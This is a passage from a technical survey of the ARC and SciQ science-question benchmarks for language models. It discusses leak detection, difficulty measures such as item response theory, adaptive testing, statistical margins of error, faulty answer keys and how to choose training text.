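A search for leaked questions can also wrongly flag SciQ questions that share wording with a textbook. The amines question and its textbook sentence share nine words in a row, from "bonded" to "amines", so a search for eight-word runs would flag the question even if the model had seen only the textbook. A search for 13-word runs would avoid this error, but it would also miss a leaked copy with a few words changed. Many SciQ questions are too short to contain a 13-word run. The one about radioactive decay has seven words, so a search can only look for the whole question.

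Searches of this kind miss questions that have been thoroughly reworded or translated. They also require access to the training data, which many developers keep private.

Models may score higher on flagged questions than on unflagged ones even without a leak, because a question about a well-known fact can overlap with many web pages and also be easier to answer. There may also be too few flagged questions for a precise comparison. If a search flagged 10% of the Challenge Set's test questions, a score of 90% on those 117 questions would have a margin of error of about 5 points.

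Testers who can't see the training data have to look for signs of a leak in the model's answers. The memory prompts that Balepur and colleagues used are one way to do this, but they detect only a remembered letter. A model that had memorised "luster" as the answer to the mineral question, but not its letter, would seem not to have seen the question before. The researchers also point out that training on copies with shuffled options would defeat the test.

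Nowak and colleagues tested 13 models on ARC with the options in different orders and marked by dashes instead of letters. No model scored more than 0.9 points higher in the published order than in the altered ones, so the models were evidently not relying on remembered positions. But moving the options, too, cannot rule out that they remembered the wording of the answers.

Researchers can test for memorisation of leaked questions by asking for the same fact in new words. For example, a question about amines could become "Which element sets amines apart from hydrocarbons?" A model's score should drop on the reworded questions if it has memorised only the original wording, but not if it has learned the chemistry.

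A lower score on the new version does not prove a leak, because rewording can make a question less clear or a distractor more plausible. The tester needs to compare the result with those of models that cannot have seen the original. An unchanged score does not rule out a leak either, since a model can learn a fact from a leaked question and then apply it to a new one.

### How much a leak can add

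A controlled experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one with some of the test questions in its training data and one without, and compare their scores on those questions. Arithmetic sets a limit on the result. If a model would score a without a leak, and a share c of the questions leaks at random, its expected score is at most

a + c × (1 − a)

If a fifth of the questions leak, and a model remembers all the leaked answers without getting better at the other questions, its score would rise from 50% to 60%, or from 95% to 96%. Leaks can therefore make a weak model look much better than it is. The gain for a strong model is small, but one point on the Challenge Set is about 12 questions, which can be enough to reverse the order of two models near the top.

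## Measuring how hard a question is

An ordinary ARC score gives every right answer the same credit, whether nearly all models can answer the question or almost none can. With a measure of difficulty, testers can pick questions that suit a model's level and check whether a model that has seen only easy examples can answer hard questions. But there are several such measures, and they often disagree.

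### Ways to rank the questions

| Measure | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| School grade | The exam that included the question | Every exam mixes easy and hard questions |
| Expert rating | A person's judgement, from 1 (easy) to 3 (hard) | The scale is coarse, and experts differ |
| Cognitive skill | The kind of thinking required, from 1 (remembering) to 5 (evaluating) | Remembering an obscure fact can be harder than applying a familiar one |
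| Length | Words in the question or characters in the answer | A long question can be simple |
| Easy–Challenge label | Whether two simple solvers both failed | It reflects those two solvers and their lucky guesses |
| Loss of small models | How little probability small models give the right answer | Larger models may find different questions hard |
| Share of models that fail | The results of many models | It depends on the models and on how testers score them |

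*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) applied all of these measures except the Easy–Challenge label and the share of failures to 4,521 questions from both parts of ARC. The skill levels come from Bloom's taxonomy, which educators have used since 1956. For the loss, the researchers trained four models of about 7 billion parameters on 5 to 900 questions and averaged the models' confidence in each right answer.

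Llama 2 70B was less accurate on the harder ARC questions whichever of these measures was used, so each captures something real about difficulty. But the researchers describe the rank correlations between the measures as "fairly low" (a rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated). A question from an 8th-grade exam may therefore be short, ask only for a remembered fact, and be easy for a small model.

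### Hard questions after easy examples

People can usually check the answer to an easy question, but they may be unable to label the hardest problems they want a model to solve. Hase and colleagues therefore tested whether easy examples could replace hard ones. They gave Llama 2 70B ten worked examples and tested it only on hard questions. When they measured difficulty by school grade, the easy examples came from grades 3 to 5 and the hard questions from grade 8.

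They summarise the results with a ratio called the supervision gap recovered:

supervision gap recovered = (E − U) / (H − U)

E is the model's accuracy on the hard questions with easy examples, H is its accuracy with hard examples, and U is its accuracy with no examples. If a model scores 80% with no examples, 89% with easy ones and 90% with hard ones, the ratio (E − U)/(H − U) is 9/10, or 90%.

Across ARC and three other question sets, the ratio was between about 70% and 100%. On ARC alone it was at least 96%:

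| How the researchers defined "hard" | Supervision gap recovered on ARC | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| School grade | 96% | ±10 |
| Expert rating | 98% | ±36 |
| Cognitive skill | 100% | ±20 |

Across all the ARC questions in the study, ten randomly chosen examples raised the model's accuracy from 85.9% to 91.8%, so even a ratio near 100% can reflect only a small gain.

Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and that easy examples do this about as well as hard ones. Consistent with this, fine-tuning the model on 160 ARC questions gave an accuracy of 89.5%, slightly lower than with ten examples in the prompt.

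Hase and colleagues reject the simpler explanation that the examples only show the model what form an answer takes. They tried trivially simple examples in the right format and found that accuracy depended on how hard the examples were. However, they ran this check on two of the other question sets and not on ARC, where the format may explain more of the gain. They also could not rule out that the hard questions and their answers were in the model's training data.

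The ratio fell when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college-level science and mathematics questions, 8th-grade ARC examples recovered 74% of the gap and 3rd-grade examples recovered 57%.

In a later study, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked 1,170 Challenge questions by how well 5,611 language models had done on them. They split the questions by difficulty into ten groups of equal size, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. They did the same with five other question sets. In general, training helped most on questions of similar difficulty, and sometimes lowered accuracy on questions of very different difficulty. The study looks like a failed replication of earlier work, which the researchers argue overestimated how well models generalise from easy questions to hard ones.

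On ARC, though, training on any group barely changed accuracy. If hard examples don't help either, H − U is close to zero and easy examples have no gap to recover. Kordi and colleagues also started from models already trained to follow instructions, while Hase and colleagues mainly used a base model. If examples work by drawing out knowledge, they should add little to a model that can already answer exam questions. The two studies' ARC results are therefore compatible.

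The disagreement is more serious for mathematics, where a model may need to learn longer chains of steps. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did worse when it was trained on only easy or only hard problems and tested on the other kind. Training on both gave the best results.

### Item response theory

The share of models that fail a question is a fair measure of difficulty only if the same models have tried every question. A question that only strong models have tried will look easier than it is. Item response theory, which examiners developed for human tests, avoids this by estimating each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together.

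It starts from a table with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 or a 0 for a right or wrong answer. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the table. For questions with four options, one version of the formula is

P = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the model answers correctly, and exp(x) means e to the power x. θ (theta) is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply P rises as ability passes difficulty. The 0.25 is a guessing floor, the chance that a model with no relevant knowledge picks the right option.

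| Ability compared with difficulty | P when a = 1 | P when a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit below | 45% | 29% |
| Equal | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| One unit above | 80% | 96% |

For example, if a = 1 and a model's ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, exp(−1) is 0.37, so the probability of a correct answer is 0.25 + 0.75/1.37, or 0.80. A question with a = 3 separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it much better than a question with a = 1.

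The formula extends the usual correction for guessing, k + (1 − k)/4, where k is the chance of knowing the answer. It replaces k with 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), which depends on both the model and the question.

The floor is a weak point because the formula cannot produce a probability below 25%, yet a tempting distractor can make weak models do worse than chance, as plain search did on the Challenge Set. When Kordi and colleagues estimated a separate floor for each question, some easy questions came out as hard ones that models had guessed correctly. When they also capped the predicted success of the best models, questions that no model got right ended up in the middle of the difficulty scale. They settled on the simplest version, with no floor and the same discrimination for every question. If every model has attempted every question, this version ranks the questions in practically the same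 order as the share of models that fail them.

Discrimination can also expose a wrong answer key. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound question, but if the key is wrong, strong models may do worse because they choose the correct answer more often. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used this pattern to search seven benchmarks for faulty questions, based on the results of 114 models. Of the 200 questions it flagged most strongly, 95% were faulty.

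### Difficulty scores for ARC

Hugging Face's leaderboard published each model's answer to each question, so researchers rarely have to run thousands of models themselves. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used these records to give each ARC question a difficulty between 0 and 1. The method set a minimum chance of answering correctly by guessing, but assumed the same discrimination for all questions, meaning that each one separates stronger models from weaker ones equally sharply.

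The estimates can be very precise. When Kordi and colleagues repeated their analysis with a random quarter of the models, the ranking of questions by difficulty hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.998. Far fewer models may be enough. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes stable estimates from 12 models of widely different ability, each answering every question up to 32 times.

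These scores are precise, but they reflect more than how hard the science is. Kordi and colleagues give the example of a 3rd-grade question in which a force pushes a ball rolling along the ground in the direction it is already moving. The right answer is "It moves faster in the same direction it was moving." The question scored in the hardest tenth, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong.

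These models probably know what a push does to a ball. The leaderboard used cloze scoring, which hides the other options from the model. A model that would give an answer like "it speeds up" may assign the official wording a low probability, and one of the wrong options, "It moves slower", is much shorter. The same problem affects every difficulty score calculated from the leaderboard's ARC results. Some of the "hardest" questions may be the ones most affected by hiding the options, and testing thousands more models with the same scoring would not reveal this.

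### How few questions are enough

If many questions give the same information about a model, a tester can leave most of them out. In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) cut ARC's Challenge questions to 100 and shortened five other question sets in the same way. They dropped questions that more than 95% of models answered correctly and those on which success was almost unrelated to a model's total score. They then chose the most informative remaining question for each level of ability.

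The answers to these 100 questions predicted a model's full score with a typical error of 2.1 points. Adding the answers from the other five shortened sets reduced the error to 1.4 points. Careful selection was not essential, since the best of 10,000 random samples of 100 ARC questions had an error of 1.9 points. The final version, *Metabench* (Kipnis and colleagues, 2025), had an average error of 1.24 points across the six sets. This version uses 145 ARC questions, according to the *metabench* page for EleutherAI's test software.

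With an error of 2.1 points, a tester can tell a weak model from a strong one but can't reliably rank models with similar scores. If the errors for two models are independent, their predicted scores have to differ by nearly 6 points before a tester can be 95% confident that one is better.

A test can be shorter still if it adapts to the model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, start every model on the same question. After each answer they update the estimate of its ability, then choose the question with the most information at that level:

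information = a² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of a right answer, calculated without a guessing floor. The information is greatest when p is 0.5, because the result is then hardest to predict. With a = 1, the information is 0.25 for a question that matches the model's ability and 0.045 for one that is three units too easy. Since a is squared, the method also avoids questions that separate strong and weak models poorly, many of which have wrong answer keys.

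Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulties from 102 base models. They left out fine-tuned versions, which can form clusters of nearly identical models and distort the estimates. They then tested six other models at many points during training. These are the results on ARC's Challenge Set with 100 questions:

| | Random questions | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between a model's rank on ARC and its rank on MMLU | 21.9 places | 14.5 places |
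| Fluctuation of the score during training (about 1 for a steady rise) | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| Rank correlation between score and amount of training | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The steadier scores help developers tell whether a model is still learning. On average over ARC and three other sets, a model's rank from 50 adaptive questions was 8.8 places away from its rank on a related set, compared with 9.1 places when it was ranked by accuracy on all the questions. So about 50 questions can be enough for a rough ranking, although on ARC the gap was larger than 8.8 places even with 100.

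This applies only to models within the range of ability used to estimate the difficulties. If none of the 102 models answered a question correctly, their results don't show whether it is slightly or far too hard for them. A much stronger model would quickly reach these questions, and its ability estimate would then be unreliable. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the difficulties regularly with results from newer models.

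### Whether difficulty follows the Easy–Challenge label

Easy Set questions should prove easier, but the leaderboard covered only the Challenge Set, so these studies cannot show how far the two sets overlap in difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found enough variation in difficulty within the Challenge Set to divide its questions into ten groups. When they tested two newer models, accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest.

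Item response theory can still roughly measure the gap in difficulty between the two sets. Suppose that all the questions in each set are equally hard and that a = 1. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Llama 3 70B's cloze scores were 89.6% on the Easy Set and 69.0% on the Challenge Set, which would make the Challenge Set about 1.5 units harder. The model's letter scores of 97.7% and 93.7% would make it about 1.1 units harder. Showing the options therefore shrank the gap by about a quarter on this scale, but by four fifths in percentage points.

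Difficulty also depends on which models researchers compare. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) placed ARC's Challenge Set among the five sets with the hardest questions, and found that most of its questions were hard. Current models answer more than nine in ten of them correctly, so the set no longer separates the best models from one another.

### Whether pupils and models find the same questions hard

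Kordi and colleagues found only weak positive correlations between the model-based difficulty of ARC questions and every human measure they tried, including school grade, expert rating and cognitive skill. Unlike the question about the rolling ball, an 8th-grade question about a harmful effect of building a dam was in the easiest tenth for models. The answer is that it stops sediment from flowing downstream.

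Ding and colleagues found closer agreement when they asked people to compare questions directly. Fifty participants judged which question was harder in 100 pairs from ARC, with five people judging each pair. The majority agreed with the model-based ranking 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For GSM8K's arithmetic problems, agreement was 94.2%, perhaps because people can count the steps in a calculation. Many participants said the ARC pairs were hard to rank.

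People contributed to ARC's difficulty scores in *Easy2Hard-Bench* only through this check, so a study that uses those scores measures what is hard for models. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) calls all six of its question sets "human-grounded", but people's results determine the scores in only three of them, which cover mathematics competitions, programming and chess.

A question's grade level and people's opinions of its difficulty do not show how many pupils get it wrong. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compares models with real test-takers in subjects other than science. It correlates the probability that a model answers each question correctly with the share of people who did. The correlations were highest on a set of intermediate English reading questions, at 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. On some 4th-grade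 history questions from NAEP, a national assessment of US pupils, they were negative, so models tended to do better on the questions that more pupils got wrong. Larger models did not clearly resemble pupils more than smaller ones did.

*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found that models gave poor estimates when asked directly how difficult NAEP mathematics questions were, while experts' labels of easy, medium and hard did follow pupils' results. The models gave better estimates when they were asked to play the part of students.

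*Atom Learning Model (ALM)* (2026) describes a classroom trial in which a language model wrote questions and labelled each one basic, moderate or advanced. For the 730 questions with at least five attempts, the rank correlation between these labels and pupils' results was −0.01. Five attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty, which would weaken any correlation, but a strong one should still have been visible across hundreds of questions.

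These results make it risky to assume that science questions that are hard for pupils are also hard for models, but they do not show whether that assumption holds for ARC. Researchers could test this directly with ARC's 211 questions from TIMSS, which publishes the share of pupils who answered each of its released questions correctly. With that many questions, the margin of error on a weak correlation between pupils' and models' accuracy would be about 0.13, small enough to distinguish a moderate correlation from none.

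## What scores show about a model's size and training data

Base models tend to score higher on ARC when they have more parameters and when they have trained on more text. Either effect is visible only if the scoring stays the same from one model to the next. Gu and colleagues gave 15 base models the same prompts, and these are the cloze scores of eight of them:

| Model | Easy Set | Challenge Set |
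|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| OLMo 1B | 68.3% | 38.6% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 69.5% | 38.1% |
| Pythia 6.7B | 72.6% | 44.6% |
| OLMo 7B | 78.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.6% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 89.6% | 69.0% |

The two Pythia models were trained on the same text, so the difference in their scores comes from size. The larger model has nearly seven times as many parameters and scored 9.2 points higher on the Easy Set and 13.2 points higher on the Challenge Set.

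The effect of more text is harder to isolate. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens. OLMo 1B and TinyLlama, which are about as big as the smaller Pythia, were trained on about 3 trillion and scored 5 to 7 points higher on both sets. Their developers also chose different text, so some of the gain may come from its quality. Among the three models with about 7 billion parameters, scores differ by up to 11.4 points on the Easy Set and 9.6 on the Challenge Set, so the choice and amount of text can matter almost as much as a sevenfold difference in size.

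Scored by letter, Llama 3 70B reached 97.7% and 93.7%, so a series that switched methods partway would exaggerate the rise.

Gu and colleagues did not test SciQ, but most of the SciQ scores given earlier fall in a narrow range, which suggests that the dataset stops distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones early on.

### Newer models on the Challenge Set

Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, tested 16 models on the Challenge Set. The models wrote their replies, either directly or after reasoning, and a program picked out the answers. These are eight of the results:

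| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.7% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.0% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.0% | 93.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88.1% | 95.4% |

Qwen3-4B, released in 2025, came within a point of Llama 3 70B's letter score with about a seventeenth of the parameters, though the two tests were not identical. Within a family, larger models still scored higher. Going from 4 to 12 billion parameters added 14.5 points for Gemma 3, while going from 4 to 8 billion added only 2.1 for Qwen3, which had less room to improve. A larger model from a different family can score lower, however. Minerva 7B, an Italian model, scored about 26% with either scoring method, which is close to guessing.

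None of these is among the largest models of its time. GPT-4o scored 96.0% in 2024, so stronger models could gain at most four points. That is probably why developers now tend to leave ARC out when they introduce a new model. Sassella and colleagues list the tests used in four papers introducing new models. The two older papers, on Llama 3 and DeepSeekMoE, included the Challenge Set, while those on Qwen3 and GPT-OSS instead used harder tests such as AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B scored 70% and Llama 3.1 8B scored zero, compared with a gap of 14.6 points between them on the Challenge Set.

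### How much of a difference is chance

The top four scores after reasoning in the table lie between 94.2% and 95.4%, which is too close to rank the models. A different set of 1,172 questions of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. If p is a model's accuracy and n is the number of questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Test portion | Questions | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 95% accuracy |
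|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.4 points |
| ARC Easy Set | 2,376 | ±2.0 points | ±0.9 points |
| ARC Challenge Set | 1,172 | ±2.9 points | ±1.2 points |

The difference of 0.3 points between GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B amounts to three or four questions.

A tester who has both models' answers to each question can compare the models more precisely than one who has only their totals. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If two models near 95% differ in this way on 40 of 1,172 questions, and the first is right on 26 of them and the second on 14, the first leads by 12 questions, or 1.0 point. The margin of error on that lead is about 1.96 × √40 / 1,172, or 1.1 points, so the lead could still be luck. With only the two totals, treated as independent, the margin would be about 1.8 points.

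The small English–Nepali model *Arkios* first scored 43.4% on 500 Challenge questions, with ten worked examples. Its developers later corrected this to 41.6%, the length-adjusted score on all 1,172 questions, and attributed the difference to sampling. That is plausible, since a random 500 of these questions should give a score within about 3.3 points of the full result. However, they had not recorded whether the first score was adjusted for length. If it wasn't, it should be compared with the full score on raw probabilities, 38.4%, and the gap of 5 points is too large for sampling to explain.

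### Wrong answer keys and the highest possible score

Models may be unable to gain some of the last few points because the official answers are wrong. ARC's rate of such errors is uncertain. For MMLU, *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of questions contain errors. At that rate, if every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a model that always answered correctly would score about 93.5%. Several models score higher than that on the Challenge Set, so either ARC has fewer errors that serious, or models sometimes give the official answer even when it is wrong.

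GPT-OSS-20B missed 4.6% of the Challenge questions, or about 54, which sets a rough upper limit on the number of wrong official answers. The true number could be higher if the model matched some of them by luck, by making the same mistake as the examiner, or through a leak. If 20 official answers were wrong and the model matched none of them, a model that answered every question correctly would score 98.3%, and only about 34 of GPT-OSS-20B's misses would be its own mistakes.

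Checking questions by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors often start with the ones that models get wrong. *Jais 3* describes an audit in which three judges examined suspect questions from the test sets it uses. For about half of the questions that the developers removed, at least two judges found the official answer at fault. The audit could not detect faults in questions that every selected model had answered "correctly", so it would miss any mistake that the question writer and all of those models shared.

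*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a statistical way to find such limits, though its seven test sets do not include ARC. It adds a ceiling, d, to the formula for the chance that a model of ability θ gives the official answer:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, b is the question's difficulty, a is its discrimination, and c is the floor set by guessing. The ceiling d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model would give the official answer. It is close to 1 for most sound questions and much lower for most questions whose official answer is wrong. The average of d over a whole test would estimate the highest attainable score. This estimate would be somewhat too low if some sound questions were too hard for every model tested, because these can also get a low d.

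One model trained to rate other models' replies agreed with 78% of the official answers that the audit had judged wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have agreed so often because its training data overlapped with the tests or because its developers tuned it too closely to them.

### Why ARC is still useful for small models

Small models are far from the ceiling, and even weak ones can beat chance when a tester uses cloze scoring. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how well 30 tests separate models at different training budgets. They compared two quantities:

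signal = (best model's score − worst model's score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores during training / their average

A test is useful for comparing models if the signal is many times larger than the noise. The researchers measured the signal at each level of training computation using at least eight base models trained with similar amounts of computation. They measured the noise using the last 30 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of an OLMo 2 model.

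| Size of OLMo 2 model | Easy Set: signal | Easy Set: signal ÷ noise | Challenge Set: signal | Challenge Set: signal ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10.2% | 7.9 | 19.3% | 9.4 |
| 7 billion | 3.5% | 5.8 | 8.1% | 5.9 |
| 13 billion | 1.8% | 3.9 | 3.3% | 2.3 |
| 32 billion | 1.8% | 5.1 | 6.4% | 4.7 |

The gap between the best and worst models on the Challenge Set was almost a fifth of the average score at the smallest budget, and 3% to 6% at the two largest budgets.

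Harder tests, by contrast, are less informative at small budgets. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the ratio was only 0.9 at the smallest budget, so a model's own scores fluctuated more than scores differed between models. The ratio rose to 4.5 at the next budget. School science questions are therefore more useful than competition mathematics for checking whether a model with a billion parameters is learning anything.

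A small test can be more useful than a much larger one. A random sample of 1,000 questions from ARC's Easy Set predicted the ranking of larger models better than all of MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. A sample of 300 Easy questions gave a less noisy score than a set of more than 30,000 questions that a language model had written from Wikipedia articles.

Heineman and colleagues suspected that faulty questions contribute to the noise. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions have errors, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. This is weak evidence, since MMLU has 57 subjects and chance alone would produce an overlap of about 7.

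### Choosing training text with small models

ARC also helps developers decide what text to train on. Training a large model on every candidate collection would cost too much, so they train a small model on each and keep the collection that gives the best score. This works only if the same collection also gives the best score with the large model.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 25 collections of text that differed in source, deduplication and quality filtering. For each collection, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each size three times, with a different random starting point and text order each time, for a total of 1,050 models. A full training run used about 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens for the largest size.

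With 25 collections there are 300 pairs to compare. The researchers counted how often the small models picked the same winner as the largest ones:

decision accuracy = pairs with the same winner at both sizes / all pairs

Ranking by the average scores of models with 150 million parameters on ten tests, including both parts of ARC, got about 80% of the pairs right, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training one of these models takes about 2% of the computation needed for a model with a billion parameters. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating a trend from several sizes, but none beat ranking at a single size with the same amount of computation.

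ARC needed less computation than most of the other tests. Its Easy Set gave consistent predictions with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train the largest model, roughly enough to train the 4-million-parameter model, while HellaSwag needed far more.

Predictions from very small models improve when testers measure the probability a model assigns to the right answer instead of counting right answers. Decision accuracy then passed 80% for ARC and several other tests with 0.01% of the computation used to train the largest model, about enough to train a model with 10 million parameters.

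Heineman and colleagues used the same 25 collections to try a similar measure, bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(right answer) / length of the answer in bytes

An ordinary English letter takes one byte, so "luster" takes six. If a model gives it a probability of 1/64, that is 6 bits, or 1.0 per byte. If more training raises the probability to 1/16, the figure falls to 0.67. The model may still prefer "hardness", in which case its accuracy has not changed, but the lower figure shows that it has moved towards the right answer. These are the results when models with 150 million parameters predicted the ranking at 1 billion:

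| | Accuracy | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Easy Set, decision accuracy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Challenge Set, decision accuracy | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| Easy Set, signal ÷ noise at 1 billion parameters | 21.0 | 64.6 |
| Challenge Set, signal ÷ noise at 1 billion parameters | 6.6 | 44.8 |

On the Challenge Set, bits per byte correctly predicted the winner in 285 of the 300 pairs (95.0%), compared with 250 for accuracy. But by the definition in *Signal and Noise*, the small and large models are ranked on the same measure. The 95.0% therefore appears to show how well small models' bits per byte predicts large models' bits per byte, which is not quite the same as predicting which collection will produce the most right answers. Magnusson and colleagues avoided this problem by always ranking the largest models on accuracy.

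### Scores that move during training

A single small experiment can still be misleading. Over the last 30 checkpoints, the ARC-Challenge score of models with a billion parameters varied within a range of 1.7 points, or about 20 questions. This variation is separate from sampling error, since the questions were the same every time and the only difference was a slight change in the models' parameters.

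Retraining a model from scratch on the same data can change its score even more. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some training datasets, scores from repeated runs at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation of up to 2 points on most tests. If one dataset beats another by a point after a single run of each, repeating the runs could easily reverse the result.

Averaging several checkpoints removes some of this noise. In *Signal and Noise*, it raised decision accuracy on the average of all 30 tests by 2.4 points. Decision accuracy on the Challenge Set barely changed, from 94.5% to 94.6%, because these comparisons already used bits per byte.

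Both studies compare collections only in models of up to about a billion parameters, so they do not show whether the best collection would still be best at 70 billion. They also predict only scores on the same test. A model with 4 million parameters can hold very little science, yet it can already help rank the collections on the Easy Set. It may learn mostly the vocabulary of school science from the better collections, while larger models may go on to learn the facts.

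### Text that resembles school material

In 2024, researchers at Hugging Face showed that the choice of training text can raise ARC scores. They released FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for educational value. To build it, they had Llama 3 rate a sample of pages for their usefulness in primary and middle school teaching, trained a smaller program to imitate the ratings, and kept the pages it rated highly. A small model trained on the filtered pages scored 57% on ARC, while one trained on the unfiltered pages scored 46%. On MMLU, the two models scored 37% and 33%.

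Arkios trained mostly on FineWeb-Edu. Its developers compare it with published, length-adjusted scores for three other small models. The scores for Arkios here are the ones without worked examples:

| Model | Training tokens | Easy Set | Challenge Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkios (1.04 billion parameters) | 150 billion | 64.2% | 36.6% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 300 billion | 57% | 26% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 3 trillion | 55% | 30% |
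| OLMo 1B | 3 trillion | 57% | 31% |

The developers write that Arkios did this with an order of magnitude less text. This is true compared with TinyLlama and OLMo, but Pythia had only twice as much text as Arkios. The developers attribute part of the lead to the match between educational web pages and ARC's school questions, and do not claim that the model is better in general.

Differences in how the models were tested may also account for some of Arkios's lead. When Gu and colleagues tested TinyLlama and OLMo 1B on the Easy Set with five worked examples and the same adjustment for length, the two models scored 69.5% and 68.3%. Arkios scored 73.5% with ten examples, so its lead over them is 4 to 5 points instead of the 7 to 9 in the table.

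The lead also seems confined to certain subjects. On 500 HellaSwag questions, Arkios scored 54%, while Gu and colleagues measured 60.8% for TinyLlama and 65.2% for OLMo 1B. The prompts differed here too, but the result fits the developers' explanation.

### More knowledge or more familiar wording

Educational pages could raise an ARC score in two ways. They state the facts that examiners ask about, and state them often. They also use the phrases that examiners use, such as "transport materials" for what the circulatory system does, and a model that has seen a phrase many times will give it a higher probability under cloze scoring. (The filter may also favour pages of quiz questions, some of which could be ARC's own.)

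Higher accuracy is better evidence of knowledge than a higher probability for the right answer, because familiar wording can raise the probability of right and wrong options alike. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the likeliest wrong one 0.03. If training on school text triples both, the model still picks the wrong one. Familiar wording raises accuracy only if it favours the right options over the wrong ones, but in ARC the same examiners usually wrote both.

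In *DataDecide*, the total probability that small models gave to all the options, right and wrong, often predicted larger models' accuracy as well as the probability of the right option did. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may show how much a model has seen of a test's subject. A developer who chooses training text by such a measure could favour text that sounds like the exam. Because the measure predicted larger models' accuracy, that text evidently also tends to contain the right facts, or at least to help a larger model choose the official answers.

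The gain in accuracy from educational text probably comes from both knowledge and familiar wording, and the published scores do not show how much comes from each. Letter scoring would remove most of the advantage from wording, because the model only has to produce a letter. Arkios cannot be tested this way, because on an English reading test with four options it scored 23.6% by letter, about the same as guessing, but 38.7% when the program scored the text of each answer. For a model this small, a tester would have to rewrite ARC's options in everyday language and measure how much of the lead remained.

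## Whether a model knows answers it does not give

SciQ's question about the alveoli reads "What are the little sacs at the end of the bronchioles called?" A model could know the answer in at least four senses:

| Sense of knowing | What a tester would find |
|---|---|
| Recognising | Given a list of options, the model picks "alveoli" over a wrong option such as "respiratory sacs" |
| Producing | Given only the question, the model writes "alveoli" |
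| Being confident | The model rates "alveoli" as very likely to be right, and gives lower ratings to answers that are more often wrong |
| Representing internally | Numbers inside the model separate "alveoli" from "respiratory sacs", even if the model writes the wrong one |

Ordinary SciQ and ARC scores measure only whether a model can pick the right answer from a list. A model that does this well may still write a wrong answer when it has no list, or write the right one but rate it no higher than its wrong answers.

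### Taking away the options

In *Think you have Solved Direct-Answer Question Answering?*, Bhakthavatsalam, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) turned part of ARC into ARC-DA (for "direct answer"), a test in which models produce answers instead of choosing from options. Some questions, such as "Which of these items contains only a liquid?", make no sense without the options, so they began by dropping about half of ARC's questions for containing phrases such as "which of", "best" or "most".

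Five crowd workers then answered each remaining question in their own words. The researchers kept a question only if at least two workers answered it and two of the answers shared a meaningful word. Reviewers at the Allen Institute removed questions that were still too open, such as "Name an insect". They also corrected the accepted answers and added new ones. This left 2,985 questions, or 38% of ARC, with an average of nearly three accepted answers each.

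Some questions became easier in ARC-DA. The original options for "Water freezing is an example of what?" included "liquid changing to a solid" and "solid changing to a liquid", so a pupil had to tell freezing from melting. ARC-DA also accepts "phase transition", which describes both freezing and melting.

Free-form answers are harder to grade. The researchers paid crowd workers to rate each answer from 0 to 1, and also calculated F1, the measure of word overlap used for SciQ's direct-answer version. F1 ignores word order, so "from solid to liquid" gets full marks when the right answer is "from liquid to solid".

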